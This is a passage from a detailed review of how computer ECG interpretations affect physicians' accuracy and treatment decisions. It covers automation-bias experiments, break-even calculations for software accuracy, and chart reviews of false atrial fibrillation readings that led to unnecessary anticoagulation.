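In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten tested how a wrong computer reading affects treatment decisions. At teaching conferences, they presented a brief case to 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack, interpreted the ECG on it and chose how to manage the patient. Some handouts had a wrong computer reading of acute ischemia, and the others had no computer reading. They call this method of assigning handouts quasi-randomized. It should work about as well as random assignment if nobody could tell the handouts apart before taking one.

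The computer reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who had it recommended revascularization (a procedure, such as a stent or bypass operation, that restores blood flow to the heart), compared with 10% of those who did not (p = 0.01). By the formula above, the wrong reading led 22% of the residents who would otherwise have chosen something else to recommend revascularization.

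The difference was larger among residents who themselves read the ECG as diagnostic of ischemia. Of these, 54% recommended revascularization if the computer had also reported ischemia, and 25% if there was no computer reading (p = 0.048). Both groups had reached the same diagnosis, so the computer reading seems to have affected the treatment they recommended. One plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that a resident who suspects ischemia but isn't sure treats the computer's statement as a second opinion and becomes willing to recommend an invasive procedure.

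Southern and Arnsten conclude that studies of physicians' interpretations alone will underestimate the harm from wrong computer readings. A single ECG is weak support for such a general claim, though the result is a good reason to ask about treatment in later experiments. The finding that interpretation didn't change is also uncertain, because with about 50 residents in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is close to 20 points. The computer reading could have changed a fair number of interpretations without the experiment detecting it. The p-value for the subgroup result was just under 0.05 and could easily have been above it if one or two residents had answered differently.

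### Planted errors on a hundred tracings

The largest of the four experiments by number of ECGs took place at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, had 30 fellows read the same 100 ECGs three times, producing 9,000 interpretations. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other fields, such as oncology, hematology and gastroenterology. On average, the fellows were in their third year of postgraduate training, and all worked regularly in the hospital's emergency department.

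Three experienced cardiologists agreed on the correct diagnosis for each tracing. Of the 100 tracings, 11 were normal, 12 showed atrial fibrillation or flutter, 8 showed a paced rhythm and 10 showed an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one). In all, 23 showed a life-threatening condition. The investigators removed the machine's diagnoses and measurements and printed the tracings on paper.

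In one phase the fellows wrote their diagnoses without help. In another, each ECG came with a single diagnosis, which the investigators had made wrong for half of the ECGs. The fellows could confirm it, or dismiss it and write their own. Half of the fellows started with the unaided phase and half with the single-diagnosis phase. The two phases were four weeks apart, and nobody learned any results until the experiment was over. A final phase tested a possible safeguard by giving the fellows four diagnoses to choose from.

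Two cardiologists graded every answer as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. One tracing showed a heart attack with ST elevation together with right bundle branch block. A fellow's answer was graded almost correct if it named only the heart attack, but dangerously incorrect if it named only the bundle branch block, because a patient with that diagnosis might not receive treatment for the blocked artery.

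The cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong diagnoses and the other fellows accepted 42.3%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but with only 15 fellows in each group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 12 points. The result therefore doesn't show that the groups are equally susceptible.

Both acceptance rates are well below the 67.7% that Tsai and colleagues found. The share of otherwise error-free judgments lost must be lower too, at most 31% for the cardiology fellows and 42% for the others, compared with 51% for Tsai's residents. Novotny and colleagues do not report how often fellows made the planted diagnoses without being shown them, so these upper limits come from applying the formula as if they never did.

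The source of the errors may explain much of this gap. A program's own mistake usually has some basis in the tracing, such as an irregular rhythm that isn't atrial fibrillation. A planted diagnosis may have none, and a fellow who knows the basic patterns can reject it quickly. The Brno fellows may also have become suspicious after seeing many wrong diagnoses. Part of the gap could also come from Tsai's team scoring agreement differently.

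Physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis often did not find the right one. *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, a 2018 conference talk on the same experiment, gives the share of correct answers. The cardiology fellows rejected 69% of the wrong diagnoses but gave a correct answer on only 42% of those ECGs. The other fellows rejected 58% and answered 27% correctly. Some of the remaining answers were probably "almost correct".

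### What the falls of 43% and 59% compare

Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the same 9,000 interpretations in *Automation bias in medicine*, with more attention to the fellows' confidence. The two papers describe the same experiment, so a review that counts them separately counts the same 30 fellows twice.

The abstract of the later paper reports that accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" for the cardiology and other fellows when they saw an incorrect diagnosis. The figures in the conference talk show that these drops are not relative to reading the ECG unaided, as a reader would naturally assume.

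| | Correct answers, right diagnosis shown | Correct answers, wrong diagnosis shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows | 84.86% | 41.66% | 43.20 points |
| Other fellows | 86.38% | 27.43% | 58.95 points |

The reported falls of 43 and 59 percentage points are the differences between the fellows' scores on ECGs with a right diagnosis and on ECGs with a wrong one. The relative falls would be 51% and 68%. More importantly, the comparison leaves out the unaided readings. A right diagnosis raised the fellows' scores and a wrong one lowered them, so each reported fall is the sum of the two effects. Each ECG in this phase also had only one diagnosis, so each fellow saw the right and wrong diagnoses on different tracings, and one half of the tracings may have been harder than the other.

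The 2017 paper contains a better estimate of the harm, from a regression that predicts whether an answer was correct. It gives odds ratios for no diagnosis, a right diagnosis and several diagnoses, but not for a single wrong diagnosis, which must therefore be the baseline. The odds of a correct answer (its probability divided by the probability of an incorrect one) were 1.40 times as high with no diagnosis as with a single wrong one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.60).

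The cardiology fellows were 41.66% correct when shown a wrong diagnosis, which is odds of 0.4166 / 0.5834, or 0.714. Multiplying by 1.40 gives odds of 1.00, or a probability of 50%. The same calculation for the other fellows raises 27.43% to about 35%. By this estimate, a wrong diagnosis lowered the fellows' accuracy by seven or eight percentage points compared with no diagnosis. The confidence interval corresponds to a drop of four to 12 points.

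These are approximations, because the regression applies one ratio to both groups and adjusts for the fellows' experience and confidence. The interval is probably too narrow, because the regression, as the paper describes it, doesn't account for the similarity between answers from the same person, and each fellow gave 300 of the 9,000 answers. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the regression, because Novotny and colleagues also compared each fellow's results between conditions and found significant differences in both groups.

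The effects of a wrong reading compared with no reading can now stand side by side.

| Outcome | No computer reading | Wrong computer reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues: resident makes the computer's error | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 points |
| Tsai and colleagues: resident is correct | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 points |
| Southern and Arnsten: resident recommends revascularization | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
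| Novotny and colleagues: cardiology fellow is correct | about 50% (estimate) | 41.7% | about −8 points |
| Novotny and colleagues: other fellow is correct | about 35% (estimate) | 27.4% | about −7 points |

Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in Brno as in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, although the readers, the tracings and the source of the errors all differed. This makes it more likely that the earlier fall was real and that Tsai's experiment was too small to confirm it. An effect of about eight points is far smaller than the figures in the 2018 abstract suggest.

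The loss of accuracy is also far smaller than the acceptance rates. The cardiology fellows accepted 31% of the wrong diagnoses but lost only about eight points of accuracy, so they probably would not have read most of the ECGs on which they accepted an error correctly anyway. Such ECGs are common in these tests, which use difficult tracings and inexperienced readers. A physician who reads nearly every ECG correctly would lose more accuracy with each wrong computer reading they accepted, but would presumably accept fewer.

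### How the test conditions affect the results

In Brno, half of the single diagnoses were wrong. No study of real computer readings has found an error rate near that, except by counting minor disagreements. The program that Shah and Rubin tested was wrong about the rhythm on 12% of ECGs. In Swedish primary care, Lindow and colleagues found that 9% of computer readings of atrial fibrillation or flutter were wrong. Even Kraik and colleagues, who defined errors broadly, found a rate of 39.5%.

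The total harm from an eight-point fall in accuracy depends on how often the computer is wrong. If it misreads 500 of 1,000 ECGs, readers make 40 fewer correct diagnoses. If it misreads 120, they make about ten fewer. These numbers cover only the ECGs that the computer misreads.

A high error rate may also make readers more careful. The Brno fellows received no feedback, but they could see without it that "normal sinus rhythm" was the wrong diagnosis for an obviously paced tracing. After a few such mistakes, a sensible reader starts checking everything. A physician whose machine is usually right has less reason to check, and might accept a larger share of its errors than the fellows did.

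The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a partial test of this idea, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This 60-point gap is almost the same as the 59-point gap for the non-cardiology fellows in Brno, so an initial run of correct suggestions doesn't obviously produce a larger effect. But mammograms and ECGs are different enough that the match could be a coincidence, and ten suggestions are few compared with the thousands of printouts a physician sees in a few years of practice.

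The Brno fellows had no information about the patients. Hillson et al. and Southern and Arnsten supplied short case descriptions, which are closer to practice but still leave out most of what a physician learns at the bedside. A patient's history can make a wrong reading less believable or more so. Any physician who spoke to the symptom-free 37-year-old whose checkup ECG the computer read as an acute heart attack would have doubted the diagnosis. But when a patient complains of palpitations and the computer wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, the history makes the error more believable. Experiments without histories can't show which happens more often.

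All four experiments had few readers, and some had very few wrong readings. Adding physicians doesn't make up for having few tracings. If Southern and Arnsten had tested 1,000 residents with their one ECG, they would have known its effect precisely but still had little basis for predicting the effect of another. Hillson and colleagues used two wrong rhythm readings, and the share of physicians who corrected them differed by 14 points. The Brno experiment is much stronger in this respect because it gave each fellow 50 wrong diagnoses, but all its readers came from one hospital. Novotny and colleagues note that their fellows had limited experience and that they were unable to repeat the experiment with senior physicians.

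Finally, a wrong answer in these experiments harmed nobody. Physicians may take more care when a patient's health depends on the answer, and outside an experiment they can repeat the ECG, look up an older one or ask a colleague. The Brno fellows could not consult anyone or look anything up, but they had no time limit, while a physician in a crowded emergency department may have a few seconds for each tracing.

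The lack of consequences matters most for treatment decisions. A resident in Southern and Arnsten's experiment could recommend revascularization by marking a sheet of paper. In a hospital, the resident would have to call a cardiologist, who would normally look at the ECG and the patient before putting a catheter into an artery. The 20-point increase in recommendations would therefore lead to a smaller increase in procedures. But a physician who misreads an ECG can prescribe an anticoagulant without calling anyone.

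## Whether computer readings help physicians on balance

A wrong computer reading makes physicians less accurate, but most computer readings are right, and a correct one can prevent a physician from misreading the ECG. Such misreadings are common. Guo and colleagues mention one study in which cardiology residents were right only 58% of the time. In another, most doctors, including many cardiologists, could not recognize a long QT interval, which can precede a fatal rhythm. The software measures that interval on every ECG.

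If physicians and computers make partly different mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone. Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, describes a primary care study of atrial fibrillation in which the computer outperformed general practitioners and practice nurses. Combining human and computer readings worked best, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 91%. However, in a group where 10% have atrial fibrillation, only 53% of the combination's positive results would be correct.

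Testing whether computer readings help on balance requires comparing physicians with and without them on a set of ECGs, most of which the computer reads correctly. Four studies published between 1983 and 2023 made this comparison. Physicians did better with the computer readings in all four, though in one the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Experienced readers

Milliken, Pipberger and colleagues (1983), in *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation*, gave nine experienced readers the ECGs of 180 patients with a range of heart abnormalities. Each patient's diagnosis had been established from evidence other than the ECG. The readers interpreted the ECGs first without the computer's report and then with it. When only diagnoses stated with high probability were counted, their average accuracy was 54% without the report and 62% with it.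 The computer's accuracy was 76%.

The readers improved by eight points, but they would have improved by 22 if they had copied the computer. In this study, they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. That finding doesn't carry over directly to the machines in most hospitals, because this program, developed at the US Veterans Administration, used Bayesian classification instead of rules. Bayesian classification combines many measurements into a probability for each disease, and Milliken and colleagues credit it with most of the improvement. In the 1991 comparison by Willems and colleagues, the typical program was less accurate than the cardiologists. The readers in the 1983 study also saw the computer's report only on their second look at each ECG, so some of their improvement may have come from looking again.

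Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The Impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, avoided that problem by using 40 pairs of clinically similar ECGs. Only one ECG in each pair had a computer reading, and 22 cardiologists each read all 80. With the computer readings, the cardiologists took 28% less time on average and agreed significantly better with an expert benchmark. Their false positives did not increase, as they probably would have if the cardiologists had just copied an overcautious program.

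The computer readings helped most on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses. A cardiologist needs little help recognizing an unambiguous finding, so part of the benefit may have come from having a ready-made list to check, which saves writing and makes it harder to forget an item. That is useful to someone with many ECGs to sign, but it is little evidence that the readings help with difficult tracings, where programs make most of their errors. The family physicians and internists tested by Hillson and colleagues saved almost as much time (25%) and were also more likely to agree with the computer when it was wrong.

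### Junior doctors and other less experienced readers

Goodacre and colleagues (2001) tested ten junior doctors in emergency medicine, who may have to act on an ECG before anyone more senior has seen it. The doctors made major errors in 18.4% of their interpretations with the computer reading and 22.4% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but ten doctors could easily be too few to detect a real improvement of four percentage points, which would prevent one major error in every 25 ECGs.

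*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) reports by far the largest comparison. Its 892 participants included 259 residents, 137 medical students, 123 cardiology fellows, 82 nurses and 44 primary care physicians. Each participant read 30 ECGs with clinical information, then read the same 30 again in random order with the computer readings added. Accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 16.0), and participants spent 52 seconds less on each ECG. Every professional group improved, with gains ranging from 10.9 points for cardiology fellows to 19.9 for medical students.

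With so many participants, chance can't explain the gain. But everyone first read the ECGs without help, so the 15.1 points combine the effects of the computer readings and of seeing each ECG a second time. A participant might remember a tracing, or notice something missed on the first attempt. The time saved is even harder to interpret, because people are usually quicker with a tracing they have already studied. In *ECG Interpretation Proficiency of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues report that a similar group of 1,206 people averaged 142 seconds per ECG without help. If the 892 participants started at about the same speed, they saved more than a third of their time, compared with 28% for Brailer's cardiologists, who never saw the same tracing twice.

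The practice effect was small in *EDUCATE* (2024), a teaching trial by many of the same researchers. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues tested a control group twice, four months apart, with no learning materials in between. Scores rose by only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, so people evidently learn little that lasts from taking a test of this kind. But people remember a tracing much better after an hour or a day than after four months, so the practice effect could have been larger in the 2023 study if its two phases were close together. Even so, practice alone seems unlikely to account for most of a 15-point gain. The two effects could have been separated if half the participants had started with the computer readings.

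The number of wrong computer readings among the 30 is just as important, but neither the study's abstract nor the two articles GE HealthCare published about it give that number. If all 30 were right, the study measured the benefit of right readings, which few people dispute, and didn't test the harm from wrong ones.

The study also has close ties to GE HealthCare, which sells this software. According to the study's MEDLINE record, four of its 21 authors worked for GE HealthCare and three for the hospital company HCA Healthcare. Kashou had received research funding from GE HealthCare and is the founder and chief executive of The EKG Guy. These ties are a good reason for an independent group to repeat the study, though they don't make the result wrong.

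The participants were not typical of the people who make final decisions about ECGs. GE HealthCare's *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation* reports that 71.8% of them had five hours or less of ECG training. Kashou argues in GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* that the findings apply to everyone who reads ECGs, including cardiologists, but the article acknowledges that no practicing cardiologists took part. The smaller gain among cardiology fellows suggests that practicing cardiologists would gain even less, though Brailer's results suggest that they would gain something.

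### Right readings that physicians reject

A right computer reading helps only if the physician accepts it. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, tested 23 physicians at the University Hospital Würzburg who had an average of about four years' experience. Each read three ECGs without help and three with a written diagnosis. The diagnosis was always correct, but the investigators told the physicians that it came from a very good, though not perfect, algorithm. (Another three ECGs had the relevant segments marked instead.)

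The physicians scored 56% without help and 80% when shown the correct diagnosis. Some of the missing 20 points came from partly correct answers, which received half credit. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that physicians who couldn't find the evidence on the tracing may have thought the diagnosis was wrong. Eye tracking showed that physicians spent almost the same share of their time looking at the relevant segments with the written diagnosis (32%) as without it (31%). These figures are rough because there were three ECGs per condition and usable accuracy data from 21 physicians.

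A physician who can't tell from the tracing whether the computer's reading is right may reject a correct reading or accept an incorrect one. A warning to distrust the computer might therefore make physicians less likely to accept correct readings as well as incorrect ones. Whether that would help patients depends on how often the computer is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How often the computer has to be right

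The crossover experiment by Tsai and colleagues measured both effects in the same residents. A right computer reading raised their accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.4. If *q* is the share of computer readings that are right, then

average change in accuracy = *q* × 15.0 − (1 − *q*) × 8.4.

The change is zero when

*q* = 8.4 / (15.0 + 8.4) = 0.36.

By this estimate, computer readings help more than they harm if more than about 36% of them are right. The program Shah and Rubin tested was right 88% of the time. In 1,000 readings from a program that accurate, the residents would gain 132 correct answers from the 880 right readings and lose about ten from the 120 wrong ones.

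A program could be wrong more often than right and still help, because residents reject some of the wrong readings and would have misinterpreted many of those ECGs anyway. In the Brno experiment, half of the single diagnoses were wrong, yet cardiology fellows averaged 63% across right and wrong diagnoses, compared with an estimated 50% unaided. The other fellows averaged 57%, compared with about 35% unaided. Novotny and colleagues found that diagnostic suggestions significantly increased accuracy overall. However, a right suggestion in Brno was the complete answer, so it probably helped more than the usual list of statements on a printout.

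Kashou's residents gained 14.4 points, almost as much as Tsai's residents gained from correct readings alone. If both groups responded to the computer in the same way, about 97% of the readings in Kashou's study must have been correct. Alternatively, correct readings may have helped Kashou's residents more than Tsai's, or practice may have contributed to the gain.

### When a wrong reading costs more than a right one gains

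The 36% threshold treats every correct answer as equally valuable. Suppose instead that an error caused by the computer does *w* times as much harm as a correction does good. The threshold then becomes

*q* = (*w* × 8.4) / (*w* × 8.4 + 15.0).

With *w* at 10, the computer has to be right about 85% of the time. The estimate of an 8.4-point loss from a wrong reading is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.131 implies a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the true effect could range from a 19-point loss to a small gain. The last column shows the thresholds for a 19-point loss.

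| Harm of an error relative to the benefit of a correction | Threshold with a loss of 8.4 points | Threshold with a loss of 19 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 36% | 56% |
| 3 times | 63% | 79% |
| 10 times | 85% | 93% |
| 30 times | 94% | 97% |

The tenfold weight is only an example. The actual weight, *w*, depends on the disease and on what happens after the reading. A computer reading that alerts a physician to an overlooked heart attack may save the patient's life, while a false alarm may only take up a cardiologist's time. In that case *w* is below one. It could be well above one for a false reading of atrial fibrillation that leads to years of unnecessary anticoagulants.

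Because the benefit, the harm and the error rate all differ between diagnoses, the threshold is better applied to each kind of statement than to a whole program. Shah and Rubin's predictive values for sinus rhythm (93.2%) and for any other rhythm (59.3%) both exceed 36%, but only the first exceeds 85%. Statements about infarcts seem about as reliable as those about rhythms other than sinus. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the automated reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. If those deletions were justified, the statements were right at most 55% and 68% of the time, respectively.

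Kashou suggests that trainees could learn which statements to trust, and gives sinus rhythm as an example. That is sensible, but a reliable statement may add little. Most physicians, for example, can recognize an ordinary sinus rhythm without help. If a correct reading raised accuracy by only one point and an incorrect one still lowered it by 8.4, then even with gains and losses weighted equally, the program would have to be right 89% of the time to break even. Tsai's 15-point gain is an average over many findings and probably overstates the benefit for the easy ones.

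### Missing statements and rare, serious errors

The break-even calculation counts a program's right and wrong statements but not the findings it omits. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai added "prolonged QT interval" to 5.6% of the reports and "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 3.6%. An ordering physician who gets no warning from the computer may take that as reassurance. If physicians react to missing statements as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no alert, the calculation understates the harm. Omitting a long QT interval is a particular concern because many doctors can't recognize it on their own.

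Measures of accuracy don't capture changes in treatment, such as the extra recommendations for revascularization in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*. High average accuracy can also hide a few serious errors. In the Swedish primary care study, 91% of the computer's readings of atrial fibrillation or flutter were right, enough to pass the 85% threshold. Yet Lindow and colleagues found that wrong readings had led to inappropriate anticoagulant treatment for 12 of the 988 patients, exposing them to a risk of bleeding.

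*Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* found that misread ECGs seldom lead to harm. But with 300 million ECGs performed worldwide each year, even one serious injury per 100,000 would mean 3,000 injured patients a year. An experiment in which 30 residents read 23 ECGs would be too small to detect harm that rare, even if it involved real patients.

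## What follows when a computer wrongly reports atrial fibrillation

Serious harm from a misread ECG is rare, so researchers look for it in patients' records, which cover far more ECGs than any experiment. In a chart review, experts reread ECGs on which the computer reported atrial fibrillation. Where the computer was wrong, the researchers check what the treating physician wrote, prescribed and ordered. Most of the evidence on false readings of atrial fibrillation comes from three chart reviews, published in 2004, 2012 and 2019.

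### How extra beats and artifact imitate atrial fibrillation

Premature beats can produce both signs of atrial fibrillation, irregular intervals and missing P waves. Suppose a patient's heart beats every 800 milliseconds in sinus rhythm. A premature beat from the atria arrives after 520 milliseconds, and the next normal beat follows 900 milliseconds later. The intervals now range over 380 milliseconds, nearly half their average and far more than the 15% in GE's main test. A few more premature beats at irregular times remove any pattern from the intervals. The program can then avoid the error only by finding the P waves, but a premature beat's P wave is often hidden in the preceding beat's T wave.

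*Atrial fibrillation?*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes a patient in their sixties with lung disease, heart failure, chest pain and shortness of breath. The computer reported atrial fibrillation with a fast pulse, and the overreading physician confirmed it. But the patient was in sinus rhythm with many premature beats from different parts of the atria. The P waves had different shapes, and some were hard to make out on a noisy tracing. A reader could find them by looking for a clear P wave in lead V1 and then checking lead II at the same instant.

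Artifact can hide P waves or imitate the waves of an abnormal rhythm. A Parkinson's tremor typically has four to six cycles per second, or 240 to 360 per minute, which is close to the rate of the atria in flutter. Jagadish and Hiremagalur (2023), in *Global Pseudo-Atrial Flutter on Electrocardiogram and the Importance of Clinical Correlation*, report a false flutter pattern in a patient with Parkinson's disease. Lindow and colleagues show a case in which the computer mistook movements of the patient's left leg for flutter waves. Lead I was clean because it measures the voltage between the two arms, which leg movement doesn't affect. True flutter waves would still appear when the leg was still.

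The Swedish study by Lindow and colleagues gives the most detailed breakdown of the rhythms behind false readings. It covered all 31 primary care centers in a region of about 200,000 people. The centers used a program developed at the University of Glasgow, which reported atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 adults in the first half of 2016. Two experienced readers checked each adult's first ECG, and a heart rhythm specialist reviewed the computer readings they considered wrong.

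| True rhythm | Computer reported fibrillation | Computer reported flutter |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus or atrial paced rhythm with premature beats | 43 | 5 |
| Regular sinus rhythm | 2 | 12 |
| Other fast rhythm from above the ventricles | 3 | 9 |
| Second-degree heart block | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |
| All false readings | 62 | 27 |

Premature beats accounted for more than two-thirds of the false fibrillation readings but fewer than a fifth of the false flutter readings. This fits how the two rhythms look. Artifact doesn't change the spacing of the beats, so a steady sinus rhythm with a noisy baseline still lacks the irregularity of fibrillation. Flutter can be regular, so a few evenly spaced bumps in the baseline may be enough to suggest it.

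The program's readings of atrial flutter were wrong 34% of the time (27 of 80), and its readings of atrial fibrillation were wrong 7% of the time (62 of 908). It made fewer false reports of flutter than of fibrillation, but they formed a larger share because true flutter was much rarer, with 53 correct readings compared with 846 for fibrillation. Which of the two rhythms the program reports makes little difference to the patient, since physicians prescribe anticoagulants for both on the same grounds.

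A false reading can also hide a problem that needs attention. Six of the patients with false fibrillation readings had second-degree heart block, two had sinus node pauses, and one had ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the ventricles that can be fatal.

Artifact seems to matter more in hospitals. The Swedish readers found at least minor signal disturbance on 36 of the 89 misread ECGs (40%). Stoneman, Colbert and colleagues (2022), in *Consult requests by emergency department (ED) or medical teams*, examined 21 misread ECGs from Beaumont Hospital in Dublin and found motion artifact on 13 (62%) and hard-to-see P waves on ten. Acutely ill patients may shiver or move more than people at a routine appointment. Nineteen of the 21 Dublin readings were false reports of atrial fibrillation, but the collection included only misread ECGs, so it can't show how often the software errs.

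### From the reading to the prescription

In the Swedish study, 49% of patients with false readings had a scheduled visit for something like high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% complained of palpitations. So in most cases, the printout was probably the only reason to suspect atrial fibrillation. Many people with atrial fibrillation don't notice it, so the lack of symptoms gave the physician little reason to doubt the reading.

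Lindow and colleagues found the physician's own interpretation in the records of 77 of the 89 patients. The physician had accepted the false reading in 36 of these cases (47%) and corrected it in 41. The other 12 records had no interpretation, so the acceptance rate for all 89 patients could be anywhere from 40%, if physicians accepted none of those 12 readings, to 54%, if they accepted all of them.

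Twelve patients started an anticoagulant they didn't need. One patient received a beta blocker and another received digoxin, both of which slow the heart. Physicians sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure that restores sinus rhythm, usually with an electric shock. Others had an ultrasound scan of the heart or wore a portable ECG recorder. During the six months, 13,011 people had an ECG at these clinics, so about one in 1,100 started an anticoagulant unnecessarily.

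*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reports a higher error rate in hospital patients. The researchers reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients for whom the computer had reported atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients (35%). The ordering physicians failed to correct the reading for 92 of these patients. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

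The share of patients with a false reading is higher than the share of ECGs with one because patients with true atrial fibrillation had more ECGs. Patients with a false reading had 1.2 false readings on average, while the 1,856 correct readings came from at most 1,085 patients, an average of at least 1.7 each. Repeated ECGs of the same true fibrillation therefore make the software look more reliable. When a physician first saw "atrial fibrillation" on a patient's printout, the chance that the reading was wrong may have been well above 19%.

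In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread all 10,279 ECGs in the collection, including those on which the computer had not reported atrial fibrillation. The computer had correctly reported it on 840, falsely reported it on 98 and missed it on 119. As in Sweden, the false reports often involved premature atrial beats or artifact.

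False reports were also more likely at heart rates of 60 or below, possibly because the sinus node's normal variation with breathing is often greater when the heart is slow. A ten-second recording at that rate also contains only about ten beats, so one premature beat disturbs a larger share of the intervals.

Of the 217 errors in both directions, 17 (7.8%) remained uncorrected. Some patients had inappropriate tests or treatment, but none had serious consequences.

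### Why the acceptance rates differ

| | Bogun and colleagues | Bae and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Hospital | Hospital | Primary care |
| Software | GE | Philips | Glasgow |
| Computer reports of atrial fibrillation | 2,298 ECGs | 938 ECGs | 988 ECGs, including flutter |
| False reports | 442 (19%) | 98 (10%) | 89 (9%) |
| Errors followed up | 382 patients | 217 errors, including 119 missed cases | 77 patients |
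| Left uncorrected | 92 (24%) | 17 (8%) | 36 (47%) |

The 8% can't be compared with the other two rates because it includes missed cases as well as false reports. Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if the computer read a later ECG correctly, even if the physician had overlooked the first mistake. Lindow and colleagues report the same study's correction rate as 85%, which would mean an acceptance rate of 15%. The 8% and 15% would be consistent if 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors were among the 98 false reports, but the abstract doesn't give that breakdown.

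The difference between 24% in the American journal's hospital study and 47% in Swedish primary care is harder to explain by how cases were counted. One likely reason is that hospital physicians can usually get a specialist's opinion more easily. They probably also see more ECGs. The Swedish physicians consulted a cardiologist in nine cases, and the cardiologist caught the error in all nine. If these nine are among the 41 corrections, the primary care physicians accepted 36 of the remaining 68 false readings, or 53%.

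The errors may also have differed. A program that often mistakes an ordinary sinus rhythm for atrial fibrillation gives physicians many easy errors to correct. If a newer program avoids those, the remaining errors are harder to spot, and the acceptance rate can rise even as the number of misled physicians falls. Lindow and colleagues note that several of the false readings in their study were difficult to recognize. Because each study used a different program, nobody can separate this effect from the effect of differences between the physicians.

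Physicians can leave many of a program's errors in the final reports they sign. Smith (2019) compared programs on 500 selected ECGs. When a conventional program was wrong, the final report was right only 62% of the time after a physician's overreading. Final reports were wrong on 50 of the 500 ECGs (10%). In 38 of these, the physician had failed to correct the program's error, so in about 12 the physician must have replaced a correct reading with a wrong one.

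The best-known of these acceptance rates has also been misquoted. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, an editorial by Bittencourt (2025), describes a 2004 study in which physicians left more than two-thirds of false atrial fibrillation readings uncorrected, and a third of the false readings led to inappropriate drugs. The year and subject match the study by Bogun and colleagues, but that study's figures are 24% and 10%. The editorial doesn't cite that study, and the two papers it cites for the claim are about people monitoring automated systems, one of them in a flight simulator. Bittencourt may have reversed the first proportion, since physicians in the 2004 study corrected the readings of 76% of the patients.

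The rate of inappropriate treatment is easy to misquote because it depends on the denominator. The 39 patients who received inappropriate treatment were 10% of the 382 with a false reading but 42% of the 92 whose reading the physician failed to correct. In Sweden, the 12 patients on unnecessary anticoagulants were 13% of those with a false reading and a third of those whose physician accepted it. The two studies differ more in how often physicians accepted the error than in how often treatment followed once they had.

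### A diagnosis that stays in the record

The false reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes, in 43 of the patients in the study by Bogun and colleagues. This diagnosis is particularly hard to disprove because a normal ECG the next day, which would cast doubt on permanent atrial fibrillation, is what a physician would expect between episodes. The surest way to find the error is to check the original tracing, but a physician who sees only the diagnosis in a list has little reason to do that.

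In Sweden, five of the 12 patients on unnecessary anticoagulants later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service, which Lindow and colleagues suggest should overread such ECGs routinely. The records contained no major bleeding in any of the 12. That is reassuring for these patients but says little about the risk. According to the studies that Lindow and colleagues cite, anticoagulants are associated with 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year. Over one year,

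expected major bleeds = 12 × 0.029 to 12 × 0.043 = 0.35 to 0.52.

At those rates, a group of 12 has a 60% to 70% chance of having no major bleeds in a year. If the seven patients without a recorded correction stayed on the drug for five years, they would have 1 to 1.5 major bleeds on average. Some of those bleeds would happen even without an anticoagulant, so the computer's and physician's errors would not have caused all of them. But a patient without atrial fibrillation takes on the added bleeding risk without the reduction in strokes that justifies it.

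*Erroneous electrocardiographic interpretations and its clinical implications* (2023) found that some patients were treated for false diagnoses that a physician had confirmed. A heart rhythm specialist reread emergency department ECGs with confirmed diagnoses from May 2020 to May 2021. Of the 2,282 confirmed as atrial fibrillation, 59 (2.6%) showed something else. Seven patients falsely diagnosed with atrial fibrillation received anticoagulants. The 2.6% error rate is much lower than those in the other studies, as one would expect, because it excludes false readings that a physician had already corrected.

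### Atrial fibrillation that the computer misses

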